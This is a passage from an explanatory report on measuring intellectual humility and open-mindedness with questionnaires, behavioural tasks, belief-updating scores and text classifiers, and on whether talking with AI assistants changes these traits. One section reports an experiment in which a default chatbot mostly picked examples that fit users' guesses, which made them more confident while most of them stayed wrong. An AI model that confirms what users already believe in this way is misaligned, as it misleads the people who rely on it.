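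Leary and colleagues gave people essays in favour of flossing that contained either scientific arguments or weak anecdotes. Among people who didn't floss, those with high humility scores distinguished more sharply between strong and weak arguments. The researchers had expected a smaller effect among people who flossed, but found none. In another of their experiments, participants judged a politician who had changed position after learning more. Republicans with high humility scores judged the politician more kindly than other Republicans did, but humility made no such difference among Democrats or independents.

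Alfano and colleagues used a test of overclaiming, in which participants say whether they have heard of people, places and ideas, some of which don't exist. Those who scored higher on their open-mindedness subscale were slightly less likely to claim to know the invented ones (a correlation of −0.16). The subscale was more closely related to how people like to see or present themselves, correlating at 0.33 and 0.37 with two measures of flattering self-description. An earlier study found no relationship between Leary's scale and overclaiming.

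Westbrook suspects that many of these results reflect *valuing* humility rather than having it. People who admire reason and evidence will endorse the items and tend to do well on tests of reasoning, but they may be no quicker to admit a mistake. AOT scales have the same problem of measuring the standards people endorse rather than what they do, so the correlation of 0.56 between the Comprehensive scale and a measure of open-minded thinking is weak support for either. Westbrook tested Leary's scale on 481 people and found that high scorers were only slightly less likely, if at all, to hold poorly supported beliefs. They also had a larger "bias blind spot", the tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people, which is close to what the paradox predicts.

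Other results are more favourable. Prike, Holloway and Ecker (2024), in *Intellectual humility is associated with greater misinformation discernment and metacognitive insight*, found that humbler people were better at telling true from false information, not just more inclined to call everything false. They also had more insight into their own accuracy. However, Rudnev and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Thomas Costello and others whose title contradicts the finding about insight: humility questionnaires "fail to predict metacognitive skill". Overall, the evidence suggests that the scales capture something real about how people think, but too weakly for a rise in scores to prove that behaviour has changed.

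Behaviour in live argument is the hardest test for these questionnaires, and there is little evidence on it. In *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, researchers coded humility from what people said in face-to-face debates. According to Knöchelmann and colleagues, these codes were unrelated to scores on the Comprehensive scale.

### What other people see

Friends may be able to judge a person's humility even if the person can't. Alfano and colleagues asked participants for the email addresses of people who knew them, and obtained ratings of 89 participants from people who had known them for about 14 years on average. For most personality traits, self-ratings and friends' ratings correlate at 0.40 to 0.60. In this study they correlated at 0.47 for modesty but at only 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three subscales. Participants also rated themselves as more open-minded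 than their friends did (5.78 versus 5.44 on a seven-point scale). Only 107 of the 1,402 friends and relatives invited replied, and they may have been unusually fond of the person they were rating.

In two studies, Meagher, Latendresse and Rowatt (2015), in *Contrasting self-report and consensus ratings of intellectual humility and arrogance*, had members of small groups rate one another. Students who had worked together on a course for months agreed on who was humble, but strangers who had just worked on a few tasks together did not. In both studies, people who rated themselves as humble tended to have inflated views of themselves, which is the reverse of what humility should involve. Students whom their classmates rated as humble did not show this tendency.

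This makes the classmates' ratings look more trustworthy than the self-ratings, but raters may just be reporting whom they like. Westbrook notes that on an early scale for rating others, humility correlated at 0.78 with agreeableness and 0.74 with how much the rater trusted the person. Ruth's brother could tell a researcher whether she has become easier to argue with, which she may not be able to judge herself. But he wouldn't know whether she now checks the evidence when she is alone, and he might mistake her silence for open-mindedness.

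### Humility depends on the company

Both kinds of rating rely on people having a typical level of humility to report. To answer "I am open to revising my important beliefs", Ruth would have to recall her disagreements, judge how she behaved in each and work out an average. Rudnev and colleagues argue that people can't do this and instead base their answers on what sounds right or on a few memorable occasions.

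Their alternative, which they developed with Nicholas Christakis's Human Nature Lab at Yale, is to collect reports of particular disagreements. They began with 30 interviews in rural Honduras, where people found real events easier to discuss than hypothetical ones and struggled with numerical ratings. In the finished method, people recall three recent differences of opinion: one of their choice, one in which they turned out to be wrong, and one in which they turned out to be right. For each, they describe details such as where it happened and who was involved, then answer six yes-or-no questions about what they did or thought, such as whether they listened carefully or tried to convince the other person. If they answer yes, a second question asks how much.

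The researchers used the method with 357 English-speaking and 236 Spanish-speaking people in the United States, after removing hundreds of meaningless or automated responses, and with 2,567 adults in 136 Honduran villages. Stable differences between people accounted for 26% of the variation in humility in the English-speaking sample, 19% in the Spanish-speaking one and 44% in Honduras. The rest, between 56% and 81%, was variation within the same person from one disagreement to another. (The paper's abstract gives 74% to 81%, which matches only the two American samples.)

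People reported more humility when they had been wrong than when they had been right. In Honduras, they also reported more when the other person was of higher status, such as a parent or a boss. This explained why women reported less humility than men. Women had recalled twice as many disagreements with people of lower status, such as their children (20% against 10%), and the difference in humility was no longer statistically significant once the researchers took status into account.

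These percentages show how many disagreements a study would need. The formula for Cronbach's alpha works here too, with disagreements in place of items and the share of stable variation in place of *r*. With three disagreements and a share of 0.26, the reliability of a person's average is

(3 × 0.26) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.26) ≈ 0.51,

which is poor. Raising it to 0.80 would take about 12 disagreements, or about five at the Honduran share of 0.44. Both numbers are optimistic, because the researchers had already removed measurement error from the shares.

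In the English-speaking sample, scores from the new method were unrelated to social desirability (−0.01) and correlated at 0.28 with Leary's scale. The low correlation with Leary's scale could mean that the older scale misses much of how people behave, or that three remembered arguments are too few to reveal a disposition. The new method still relies on people's own accounts, and an arrogant person may sincerely remember having listened carefully. It also asks people to recall a time when they were wrong, which works only if they can admit to one. The results depend on a statistical correction for people who say yes to everything. Without it, Hondurans appeared no humbler when they had been wrong than when they had been right.

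The humility people report can depend on whom they disagree with, which makes the effect of AI harder to isolate. People may treat an assistant as an expert or as a servant. If Ruth argued mainly with her brother in January and mainly with the assistant in June, her reported humility could change because she had a different opponent. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking only about disagreements with people and recording each person's status.

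### Choosing a scale

A study of lasting change across topics needs a general scale, and the Comprehensive scale is the best supported of the four. It has retest figures for up to three months, and its subscales can show whether Ruth has become less sure of herself, more willing to revise her views, or merely more polite. The overconfidence subscale deserves particular attention because its items are harder to endorse insincerely. In the German sample, it was the only subscale not linked to emphasising one's good qualities (−0.07). Leary's six items are a reasonable substitute when people have to answer every week. Haggard's scale has the longest retest interval, but its link with self-deception makes a rise in scores hard to trust.

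Hoyle's topic-specific scale is more suitable for measuring the effect of a single discussion, because a general scale would probably miss a change in how Ruth holds her view on plastics. Its three-item form is short enough to use before and after the conversation.

The questionnaire's main weakness is that it may confuse humility with indifference. Hoyle and colleagues found that people with moderate opinions scored higher than people with strong ones, but Westbrook points out that the study did not separate humility from not caring much about the issue. On eight of 12 topics, people who said they had based their view on their own research scored lower, with correlations between −0.23 and −0.33. An assistant could therefore raise Ruth's score by talking her out of her opinion, or lower it by getting her to read the evidence. Researchers should also measure how strongly she holds her view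 and how much the issue matters to her.

They could also give her the same three items about a subject that never came up, such as rent control, to see whether any change went beyond plastics.

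## Can open-mindedness be measured by what people do?

Questionnaires rely on Ruth to describe her own standards or habits, and even in the situational judgment test for AOT, she only picks a response on a screen. Researchers can instead give her something to read, judge or decide, and score what she does. An arrogant person who sincerely feels humble then can't get a good score just by saying so. But no task draws on open-mindedness alone, so researchers must also consider what else could raise or lower the score.

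### Choosing what to read

In *Selective exposure bias predicts views on diversity over time*, participants said whether Spain should do more to help refugees from North Africa, then chose between two lotteries. They could enter one for €10 by reading and commenting on eight arguments for the side they opposed, or one for €7 by doing the same with eight arguments for their own side. Anyone who chose the €7 lottery gave up a chance at a larger prize to avoid the other side's arguments.

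This is a real choice that costs people money, but we can learn little about a person from a single choice. Someone who would avoid the other side at any price gets the same score as someone who would switch for another euro. The choice also depends on how curious people are and how much they need the money. Ruth might turn down the packaging industry's arguments because she has already read them all, which is a good reason by Baron's stopping rule. If she chooses them, she might read them only to find mistakes.

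### Judging arguments and claims

Researchers can instead choose equally good arguments for and against a person's view and ask the person to rate them. If Ruth supports a plastics ban and rates the arguments for it 5 out of 7 on average and the arguments against it 3, she favours her own side by 2 points.

Ratings of the writer are less useful. Duke Today's *modest personality trait intellectual humility packs punch* (2017) describes a study in which people read essays for and against religion. Arrogant people rated writers they disagreed with as less moral, honest, competent and warm, while humble people were less likely to judge writers by their views. The humble readers may have been fair, but a polite reader might also call a stranger warm and honest while dismissing the essay.

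Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, had 274 Democrats and Republicans judge 80 news headlines as true or false. There were 20 true and 20 false headlines favouring each party. The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell true from false from how readily they say "true". If H is the share of true headlines that a person accepts, F is the share of false ones, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

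truth sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

acceptance threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

Suppose Ruth judges 20 true and 20 false headlines that suit her politics, and the same number that don't. She accepts 14 true and 8 false headlines from the first set, and 8 true and 3 false headlines from the second. Her sensitivity is 0.78 for both sets, so she is equally good at telling true from false in each. But her threshold for accepting a headline is −0.14 for the first set and 0.64 for the second. The difference, 0.78, is her myside bias. The average myside bias in the study was 0.66.

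People with higher AOT scores had better truth sensitivity (a correlation of 0.28). Hubeny and colleagues predicted that these people would also show less myside bias, but they showed slightly more (0.13), and the link nearly disappeared after the researchers adjusted for party (0.05). Neither AOT nor humility was robustly related to myside bias once the researchers included a second study, on COVID-19 vaccines. This supports Stanovich and Toplak's view that high AOT scorers don't favour their own side less.

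A difference in thresholds isn't necessarily unfair, however. Hubeny and colleagues note that it could come from strong prior beliefs rather than a wish to protect them. If Ruth has good grounds for her views, she should need more convincing before she believes a headline that contradicts them. People also do better on the task if they follow the news.

*The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) measured how well people can state a case they reject. On Brexit, COVID-19 vaccines and veganism, 600 people wrote three reasons for their own position and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated how much they agreed with each reason, without knowing who had written it. A reason written for the opposing side passed if people who held that view agreed with it about as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons from their own side. About 54% of these reasons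 passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism.

People who passed tended to think better of their opponents, but the strength of this link depended on the pass mark. On veganism, 58% of those who passed and 56% of those who failed denied that their opponents were immoral. Under an alternative rule that required raters to "agree" or "strongly agree", the figures were 70% and 44%. This rule made it harder for vegans to pass, because non-vegans were lukewarm even about their own side's reasons.

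Passing the test shows that people know what the other side thinks, which they need in order to weigh its case fairly, but not that they do weigh it fairly. Brand and colleagues removed insults before anyone rated the reasons, so a contemptuous writer could pass. Ruth could also improve her score by repeating objections she had learned from her assistant.

### Taking advice

In studies of advice, people typically make an estimate, hear someone else's and then revise their own. If Ruth guesses that 20% of plastic packaging gets recycled, an adviser says 40%, and she changes her answer to 25%, she has moved a quarter of the way toward the adviser's estimate, so her weight on advice is 0.25.

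*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method for factual claims and opinions. Its 304 participants set a slider from 0 to 100, saw an AI response and could then move the slider again. People switched to the AI's side in 21.0% of trials, became surer of a view they shared with it in 28.7%, became less sure of an opposing view in 9.0% and didn't move in 22.1%. In the other 19.3% they moved away from the AI's position, in some cases because they had misread it. When the researchers counted by what people thought the AI had said, this share fell to 12.2%. A study that doesn't check comprehension could therefore mistake misreading for stubbornness.

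Moving towards advice is only a good sign if the advice is good. The AI was always right about the factual claims, so someone who believed everything it said would have scored perfectly. A better test would mix good and bad advice. It would also use human advisers, because otherwise the score partly measures trust in AI.

### Matching confidence to accuracy

According to Baron, people think well only if their confidence fits the thinking behind it. Researchers can test this by asking people factual questions and how sure they are of each answer. Someone who is 80% sure on average but gets only 65% of the answers right is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

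She could fix this by saying 65% every time, without knowing which answers were wrong, so researchers also check whether people are more confident when they are right. People's self-ratings are a poor measure of this ability. In *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, people who rated themselves better at monitoring their own thinking were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of visual puzzles.

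These scores are useful because the answers are clearly right or wrong, but the scores also depend on how hard the questions are and how much a person knows. Ruth might be well calibrated about geography but not about plastics. Also, no one argues against her in such a task.

### Revising a belief

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much people should change their beliefs when they meet opposing evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

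Suppose Ruth is 80% sure that a plastics ban would reduce litter. Her odds are 80 ÷ 20, or 4. She then reads a study whose result she judges four times as likely if she is wrong as if she is right. Her odds should fall to 4 × ¼ = 1, which is 50%, but she only drops to 70%. If she had instead read equally strong evidence for her view, her odds should have risen to 4 × 4 = 16, which is 94%, and she would have reached 93%.

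Researchers can compare these moves by taking the natural logarithm of the odds. Equally strong evidence in either direction should then move the log odds by the same amount, in this case ln 4, or about 1.39.

| Evidence | Start | Bayes' rule | Ruth's answer | Move in log-odds | Share of required move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against her view | 80% | 50% | 70% | 0.54 | 39% |
| For her view | 80% | 94% | 93% | 1.20 | 87% |

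The gap between 39% and 87% measures Ruth's closed-mindedness. If she had moved 39% of the required amount both times, she would have been too cautious but fair to both sides. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) uses the same idea in a model with separate weights for good and bad news.

Measuring changes in percentage points can hide the asymmetry or create a false one. If someone made exactly half of each required move, their confidence would fall from 80% to 67% after opposing evidence but rise only to 89% after supporting evidence, so they would appear to respond more to opposing evidence. *The Heart Trumps the Head*, which studied forecasts of the Clinton–Trump election, scored people by how many percentage points their confidence changed. Such scores are comparable only if people start from similar positions.

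Log-odds have their own problem near 0% and 100%, where small differences in people's answers change the result a lot. If Ruth rounded her 93% to 90%, she would appear to have made 58% of the required move rather than 87%. Studies should therefore use beliefs that people hold with moderate confidence.

The total amount that people revise their beliefs varies between tasks, so it is less informative than the asymmetry. Participants in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) revised their beliefs less than Bayes' rule required, especially when they had reason to be confident in their starting belief. In *Fooling Yourself* (2026), people overreacted to informative clues. An assistant that made Ruth more confident might make her revise her beliefs less without making her any less fair.

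There is also evidence of asymmetry, but most of it concerns good and bad news. *Conservative Updating* (2021) cites three studies in which people reacted differently to the two. Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, report that people follow Bayes' rule more closely for good news than for bad, and they reject other researchers' claim that the effect doesn't exist. But good news can be evidence against one's view. Someone who expected Clinton to win but hoped for Trump would welcome a poll showing Trump ahead. Researchers therefore need to ask people what they want to be true as well as what they believe.

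The example also relies on Ruth's own estimate that the study's result was four times as likely if she was wrong. If she had dismissed the study as industry propaganda and called the result only 1.5 times as likely, her odds should have fallen from 4 to 2.67, a probability of about 73%. Her move to 70% would then seem slightly too large. To keep her reaction to the result from affecting her estimate, researchers could describe the study's method and have her judge each possible result before she learns which one occurred.

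### Open or merely gullible?

Many experiments show people only one argument. In *Thinking about Believing* (O'Leary and Fletcher, 2024), 155 people gave their view on human gene modification, read one passage against it and gave their view again. Both groups shifted their views towards the passage's position. But in a design like this, someone who weighs arguments carefully can get the same score as someone who agrees with whatever they read last.

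Weak arguments can separate the two. Ruth might read a strong argument against her side, that a well-run trial found no reduction in litter after a ban, and a weak one, that a shopkeeper has noticed no difference. If she also reads one strong and one weak argument for her own side, the pattern of changes in her view across all four is much more informative than any single change.

| | Strong, against | Weak, against | Strong, for | Weak, for |
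|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-minded | large | small | large | small |
| Gullible | large | large | large | large |
| Biased towards own side | small | small | large | large |
| Immovable | small | small | small | small |

Montez and Harwood (2025), in *Facilitating and Hindering Accurate Perceptions of Argument Strength*, gave political arguments to 308 people and found that those with higher humility were better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Humility can even lead people to change their views less. A Cardiff University blog post, *Intellectual humility: from views of knowledge to views of people*, points out that a humble person who hears only one side is likely to realise that there are counterarguments they haven't heard. A study that used only weak arguments and counted every change as openness would score such a person as closed-minded.

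The researchers have to decide which arguments are strong, and their own political views could bias that decision. They could have people from both sides rate the arguments beforehand, or use weak arguments with obvious flaws, such as relying on a survey of six customers.

### Would the same person get the same score twice?

Nobody knows how reliably many behavioral tasks measure open-mindedness. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* lists tasks for 41 biases, but only two of the studies it reviewed reported test-retest reliability. Researchers had used only single-item tasks to measure myside bias and the tendency to revise beliefs too little.

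The headline task is better documented than most, at least within one sitting. Two other studies each gave people a task twice. *Reliable, rapid, and remote measurement of metacognitive bias* had 110 people play a game that measured their confidence, and *Consistency within change* measured how closely people's confidence was linked to how much they revised.

| Score | Within one sitting | Across sittings |
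|---|---|---|
| Truth sensitivity | 0.68 | – |
| Acceptance threshold | 0.91 | – |
| Myside bias | 0.75 | – |
| Average confidence | – | 0.86 (typically two days apart) |
| Link between confidence and revision | 0.74–0.76 | 0.43 |

Average confidence is stable, but it doesn't measure whether the confidence is justified. Belief revision, in the last row, calls for caution because people were consistent within a sitting but not from one sitting to the next.

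Asymmetry is especially hard to measure reliably because it is a difference between two noisy scores. If the scores vary equally, each has reliability *r*, and they correlate with each other at *q*, the reliability of the difference is

(*r* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*).

With *r* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5, this is only 0.4. Using many pieces of evidence on each side, rather than one, remedies the problem.

Practice can also change the scores. *Temporal stability of Bayesian belief updating in perceptual decision-making* found that the weight people gave to prior knowledge relative to new information was reasonably stable between sessions, but their uncertainty about the new information was not, possibly because the first session had taught them what to expect.

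Tasks that measure individuals unreliably can still be useful in a randomized trial, which compares group averages. *Reliability and statistical power* gives the example of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The mismatch consistently slows people down on average, but the size of the delay is a poor way to rank them. A trial could use such a task to learn whether an assistant had changed people on average, even if it couldn't show whether any one person had changed. It would need more participants to make up for the noise in individual scores.

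Tasks aren't always better than questionnaires. In *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, a study of French students at low-income schools, questionnaires predicted behaviour and school results better than tasks did. One explanation is that questionnaires ask about typical behaviour, whereas a task records someone's best effort on one occasion. A person who knows they are being scored may be fairer during a 20-minute task than they usually are.

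### When the assistant chooses the evidence

In most of these tasks the researcher chooses the evidence, but in a conversation the assistant does. Batista and Griffiths tested how this affects people in an experiment published in February 2026. They told 557 people that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a rule, but not that the rule was "all even". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated how likely they were to be right, from 0 to 100. After the first round, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat supplied the sequences, with different instructions for each of five groups.

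| What the AI did | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praised the person's thinking | 11.8% | – |
| Gave examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Behaved as it does by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the default assistant. They also lost most of their confidence, which was largely appropriate, since about 70% of them still hadn't found the rule. Users of the default assistant became more confident, although 94% of them were wrong.

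This fits the model behind the experiment, in which even an unbiased learner grows surer of a guess when the assistant picks examples that fit the guess. Batista and Griffiths also prove that a population of such learners gets no closer to the truth on average. Suppose 100 learners each give "goes up by two" a 60% chance and "all even" a 40% chance, so 60 of them guess the first and 40 the second. The assistant shows the 60 something like 8-10-12. It shows the other 40 assorted even numbers, which for eight of them also happen to go up by two. All 68 people who have seen numbers going up by two should now be 60 ÷ 68, or 88%, sure of that rule. The other 32 have seen something like 2-8-14 and rule it out. The average belief in "goes up by two", the wrong rule, is 0.68 × 88%, or 60%, the same as at the start.

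An assistant that ignored the guesses and sampled from the true rule would show an example like 2-8-14 to 80 of the 100. Average belief in the wrong rule would then fall to about 18%.

Some of the experimental comparisons are less certain than others. Fitting examples clearly raised confidence compared with contradicting ones (d = 1.04, using the standard deviation of the changes), but the difference in discovery rates, 8.4% against 14.1%, was not statistically significant. Batista and Griffiths also describe the default assistant as equivalent to the one that gave fitting examples, but for discovery they counted any difference within 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is twice the default group's discovery rate.

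Attrition was also uneven, with the final confidence rating missing for 16.1% of the random group but only 1.8% of those who saw fitting examples. If the same share of the random group was missing from the discovery results and all of them had failed, the group's discovery rate would fall to about 25%, still four times the default rate.

The experiment shows how an assistant's examples can affect people's conclusions, but it doesn't measure open-mindedness, because participants never chose what to test. In Peter Wason's original 1960 version of the puzzle, people proposed their own sequences and mostly chose ones that fitted their guess. Researchers could give Ruth that version without an assistant and count how often she tried to prove herself wrong. This would still be an imperfect measure because, as Batista and Griffiths note, looking for cases that fit is an efficient strategy when such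 cases are rare. A number puzzle also has much lower stakes than an argument about politics or a quarrel with her brother.

### Humility in what people write

Researchers can also look for humility in ordinary writing, without setting a task. D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues developed a way to do this with political posts on Reddit in *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, a paper for the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media. Three people labelled 359 posts. The signs of humility were presenting a belief as one's own without contempt, engaging respectfully with other views, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and seeking information. The signs of arrogance were us-against-them language, condescension and absolutism. A post counted as humble or arrogant depending on which signs it had more of, and as neutral if it had none.

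The labellers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), averaged 0.63. It was 0.91 for seeking information but only 0.38 for respectful engagement and 0.22 for absolutism. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 classify the posts using the same definitions. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were right with the share of true cases it found, was 0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.47 for random guessing. It mislabelled about 40% of humble posts and about 40% of arrogant posts as neutral.

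A bigger problem is that no label covers reconsidering a belief in the light of new evidence. D'Alonzo and colleagues had one but dropped it because it applied to fewer than four posts. Of the 91 humility labels that remained, 54 were for presenting a belief as one's own. "I think we should ban plastics" would count as humble even if nothing could change the writer's mind. The classifier mostly measures how people express their opinions, which is closer to politeness than Baron's standard is.

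The same researchers ran a randomized trial on a simulated version of Reddit, where participants argued with humble, neutral or arrogant AI characters about abortion, climate change or immigration. Half the participants received prompts from GPT-4.1, which suggested an improvement and offered a rewrite whenever the classifier didn't label their comment as humble. These participants could post the rewrite, edit their comment or post the original.

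Arrogant posts scored −1, neutral ones 0 and humble ones 1. The prompts raised participants' average by 0.25, equivalent to one post in four moving up a category. Compared with neutral characters, arrogant ones lowered the average by 0.12 and humble ones raised it by 0.10, so how humbly people write also depends on who they are interacting with. On eight items from the Comprehensive humility scale, the prompts had no effect (0.00 on a ten-point scale, with a margin of about ±0.14).

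The most obvious explanation for the difference is that people could post the AI's words. GPT-4.1 wrote the suggestions using the humility definitions and then scored the results by the same definitions, so pasting in a suggestion would raise a participant's score even if the participant hadn't changed. D'Alonzo and colleagues suggest that self-reports may lag behind behaviour, which is possible, but testing it would take a longer study. They also analysed only 355 of the 513 people who enrolled, and many of those facing arrogant characters had left because the discussion became too toxic.

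A trial with Ruth could avoid the pasting problem by scoring the drafts she writes before seeing any suggestions, and by collecting new writing weeks later, when she has no assistant available. She might still have picked up only the assistant's phrasing, a problem that also affects measures of receptive language in chats with a bot. To check, researchers could give her a strong argument against the view she had expressed humbly and see whether she revises that view.

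## What has changed these traits in studies without AI?

Studies without AI give a rough idea of how much open-mindedness drifts on its own and how much teachers, therapists and psychologists have managed to change it on purpose. If six months with an assistant changed Ruth's open-mindedness, researchers would have to distinguish that change from the drift. It would also be surprising if casual conversation did much more than those deliberate efforts.

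### How much do people drift?

In *Finding middle ground between intellectual arrogance and intellectual servility* (2018), Haggard, Rowatt and colleagues gave 322 American adults the limitations-owning scale twice, five months apart, and found a correlation of 0.75 between the two sets of scores. Some of the gap between 0.75 and 1 is measurement noise. The scale's reliability (alpha) was 0.87 in another of their samples, and at that reliability the two sets of scores would correlate at only about 0.87 even if nobody changed. Dividing 0.75 by 0.87 gives an estimated correlation of about 0.86 for the trait itself, so most people roughly kept their rank.

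On the Comprehensive scale, the correlation fell only slightly between one month and three, which also suggests noise more than slow change.

Researchers know less about AOT. The figure of 0.78 from Erceg and colleagues covers only 71 people over one month, so for longer periods we have to rely on related traits. *Epistemic beliefs' role in promoting misperceptions and conspiracist ideation* reports on Americans who answered questions in August and again in November 2016 about how far beliefs need evidence. *Becoming a "Hungry Mind"* cites two studies of need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* followed medical students for six years and measured the Big Five, including openness.

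| Trait | Interval | Retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AOT (11 items) | 1 month | 0.78 |
| Humility (Comprehensive scale) | 3 months | 0.70 |
| Belief in the need for evidence | 3 months | 0.58 |
| Humility (limitations-owning scale) | 5 months | 0.75 |
| Need for cognition, young children | 1 year | 0.56 |
| Need for cognition, adolescents | 2.5 years | 0.59 |
| Openness, medical students | 6 years | 0.62 |

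A retest correlation can be high even when everyone changes. If every student became half a point more agreeable, their ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be 1. The medical students' agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations over the six years, while their openness hardly changed (−0.03). Anyone testing an app on these students without a comparison group could have concluded that the app made them much more agreeable.

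### How far do therapy and training move personality?

*A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* combined 207 studies that tracked people's traits during an intervention, usually therapy. Traits changed by an average *d* of 0.37 over about 24 weeks. The result held in true experiments and in nonclinical programmes, and the changes persisted at later follow-ups. According to Brent Roberts, one of the review's authors, therapy reduced neuroticism in particular, and the other Big Five traits showed small but significant changes, except for openness, which is the closest of the five to open-mindedness.

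Other researchers asked whether therapy had changed people's traits or only their temporary states. Someone who starts therapy while depressed will probably score high on neuroticism, and the score may fall as the depression lifts. The best test would track depression and neuroticism together, but Roberts notes that too few studies had done this. Similarly, Ruth's humility score could rise because she had a calm month.

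People without a clinical problem can also change when they want to. In one trial, volunteers followed a programme to strengthen or weaken a trait of their choice. Those who wanted an increase reported an average increase of *d* = 0.52, and those who wanted a decrease reported an average decrease of 0.58. Both changed more than people who waited a month to start. Friends, relatives and partners noticed the increases (0.35), but the decreases they reported were not statistically significant (−0.22). The changes were still there three months after the programme ended. Becoming less overconfident is a decrease, so Ruth's brother might not notice it.

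Some changes last longer. In *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, participants' ratings of their own emotional stability stayed level for a year after training. However, the number of people who answered fell from 137 at the end of training to 98 a year later, and those who felt the training hadn't worked may have been more likely to drop out.

There seems to be no comparable pooled estimate for humility or AOT, and any such estimate would be hard to interpret because the scales differ in what they measure.

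### Prompts that take minutes

Porter and Schumann had people read a short article arguing that intelligence can be developed. These readers then rated themselves as humbler than people who had read that intelligence is mostly genetic. In another experiment, people rated themselves as humbler after reading about the benefits of humility than after reading about the benefits of certainty. The second result is less convincing because people who have just read an article praising humility can guess which answers the researchers hope for (a demand effect) more easily than people who have read about intelligence.

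Other prompts make people notice what they don't know. People who listed two things they didn't know about a question were less confident in their answers, which is an improvement only if they had been too confident. Explaining a policy step by step, which Levy discusses, lowers people's ratings of how well they understand it. The replication that found no move away from extreme positions also found this drop. But the drop is limited to the policy they explain. Ruth might discover that she can't explain how a plastics ban would be enforced and still be just as sure that she understands rent control.

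Ruzzante, Nuti Budini Gattai and colleagues, in *Can reasoning make you humble?* (2025), tested whether a quiz of less than five minutes could change general humility. Participants answered factual questions on several topics and completed Leary's six-item humility scale before and after. Among 260 volunteers, the average rose from 4.10 to 4.18 out of 5, or 0.14 of the starting standard deviation, which is equivalent to half of them moving one of their six answers up by one step. In a second study, 828 Italians completed the scale, then took the quiz and completed the scale again two weeks later. Their average rose from 71.1 to 72.2 out of 100, or 0.07 standard deviations.

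Neither study had a comparison group that skipped the quiz, so the gains could have come from answering the same questions twice. Ruzzante and colleagues added the two-week gap because they worried about demand effects in a single session. But people in the second study still rated their humility right after a quiz that had shown them what they didn't know.

The second study is useful for another reason. The original validation studies of Leary's scale gave no retest figures, but we can estimate one from these results. The *t* statistic for the average gain was 2.31, so the standard deviation of individual changes was about

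1.1 × √828 ÷ 2.31 ≈ 13.7 points.

The scores themselves had a standard deviation of about 14.8, so the correlation between the two sittings was about

1 − 13.7² ÷ (2 × 14.8²) ≈ 0.57.

The published averages are rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.49 to 0.65. The quiz may also have affected some people more than others. If 0.57 is about right, one person's score would have to rise by about 27 points to count as more than noise, which would bring the average participant's score almost to 100. Leary's scale could then be used to compare large groups, but it would be nearly useless for tracking Ruth alone.

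Another approach is to make people feel secure before anyone challenges them. In *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*, participants affirmed their personal values before a face-to-face debate, which made what they said humbler. This result is more persuasive than a questionnaire score because it comes from behaviour in a live disagreement, but it covers only one debate.

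Most of the early experiments with brief prompts used small or medium-sized samples, and by 2022 nobody had repeated most of them. Small experiments tend to exaggerate. With 50 people in each of two groups, a difference has to reach about

1.96 × √(2 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.39

standard deviations to be statistically significant. If a prompt's true effect were 0.15, any such experiment that found a significant benefit would report an effect more than twice as large as the real one. If journals mostly published the significant results, readers would get a very flattering picture of the prompt.

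### Talking to someone who listens

The studies most relevant to Ruth concern conversation. Some start from the idea that people can admit doubts more easily when they feel understood and cared about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites work by Reis, Lee and colleagues (2018), who found that seeing a partner as responsive in this way promotes humility. Itzchakov, Reis and Rios (2024) linked perceived responsiveness to lower prejudice, and humility and more mixed attitudes helped explain the link statistically. This kind of analysis can't prove that humility reduced the prejudice, because something else, such as a good mood, might have affected both. The idea is still interesting because the listener doesn't have to offer counterarguments.

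Thorson and colleagues at Barnard College's Social Interaction Lab (2024) tested a longer programme of four guided conversations. Participants completed a humility measure before the first conversation, immediately after the last and a month later. They also reported on their relationship with their partner after each conversation. Humility increased over time, especially among people who felt closer to their partner.

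The follow-up a month later makes this some of the best evidence that conversation can have more than a momentary effect. But the reported gain compares people with their own earlier scores, so it could partly reflect practice with the questions or a wish to please the researchers. The link with closeness doesn't show what caused the gain either, because feeling close to someone may make people humbler, but becoming more open may also make it easier to feel close.

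### Writing about oneself in the third person

People often reason more wisely about a friend's quarrel than about their own. In self-distancing, people try to get the same benefit by looking at events in their own lives as an outside observer would. For example, someone named Ruth might write, "Ruth was angry because her brother laughed at her", and then ask why he laughed. In several experiments, people showed more humility when they thought about a conflict this way than when they relived it through their own eyes.

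Grossmann and colleagues (2021) tested whether practice would make a more lasting difference. They randomly assigned people to keep a diary for a month, either from a distanced perspective or from their usual one. Before and after the month, participants wrote about events in their lives, and the researchers coded these accounts for humility. Humility increased more among those who kept the distanced diary.

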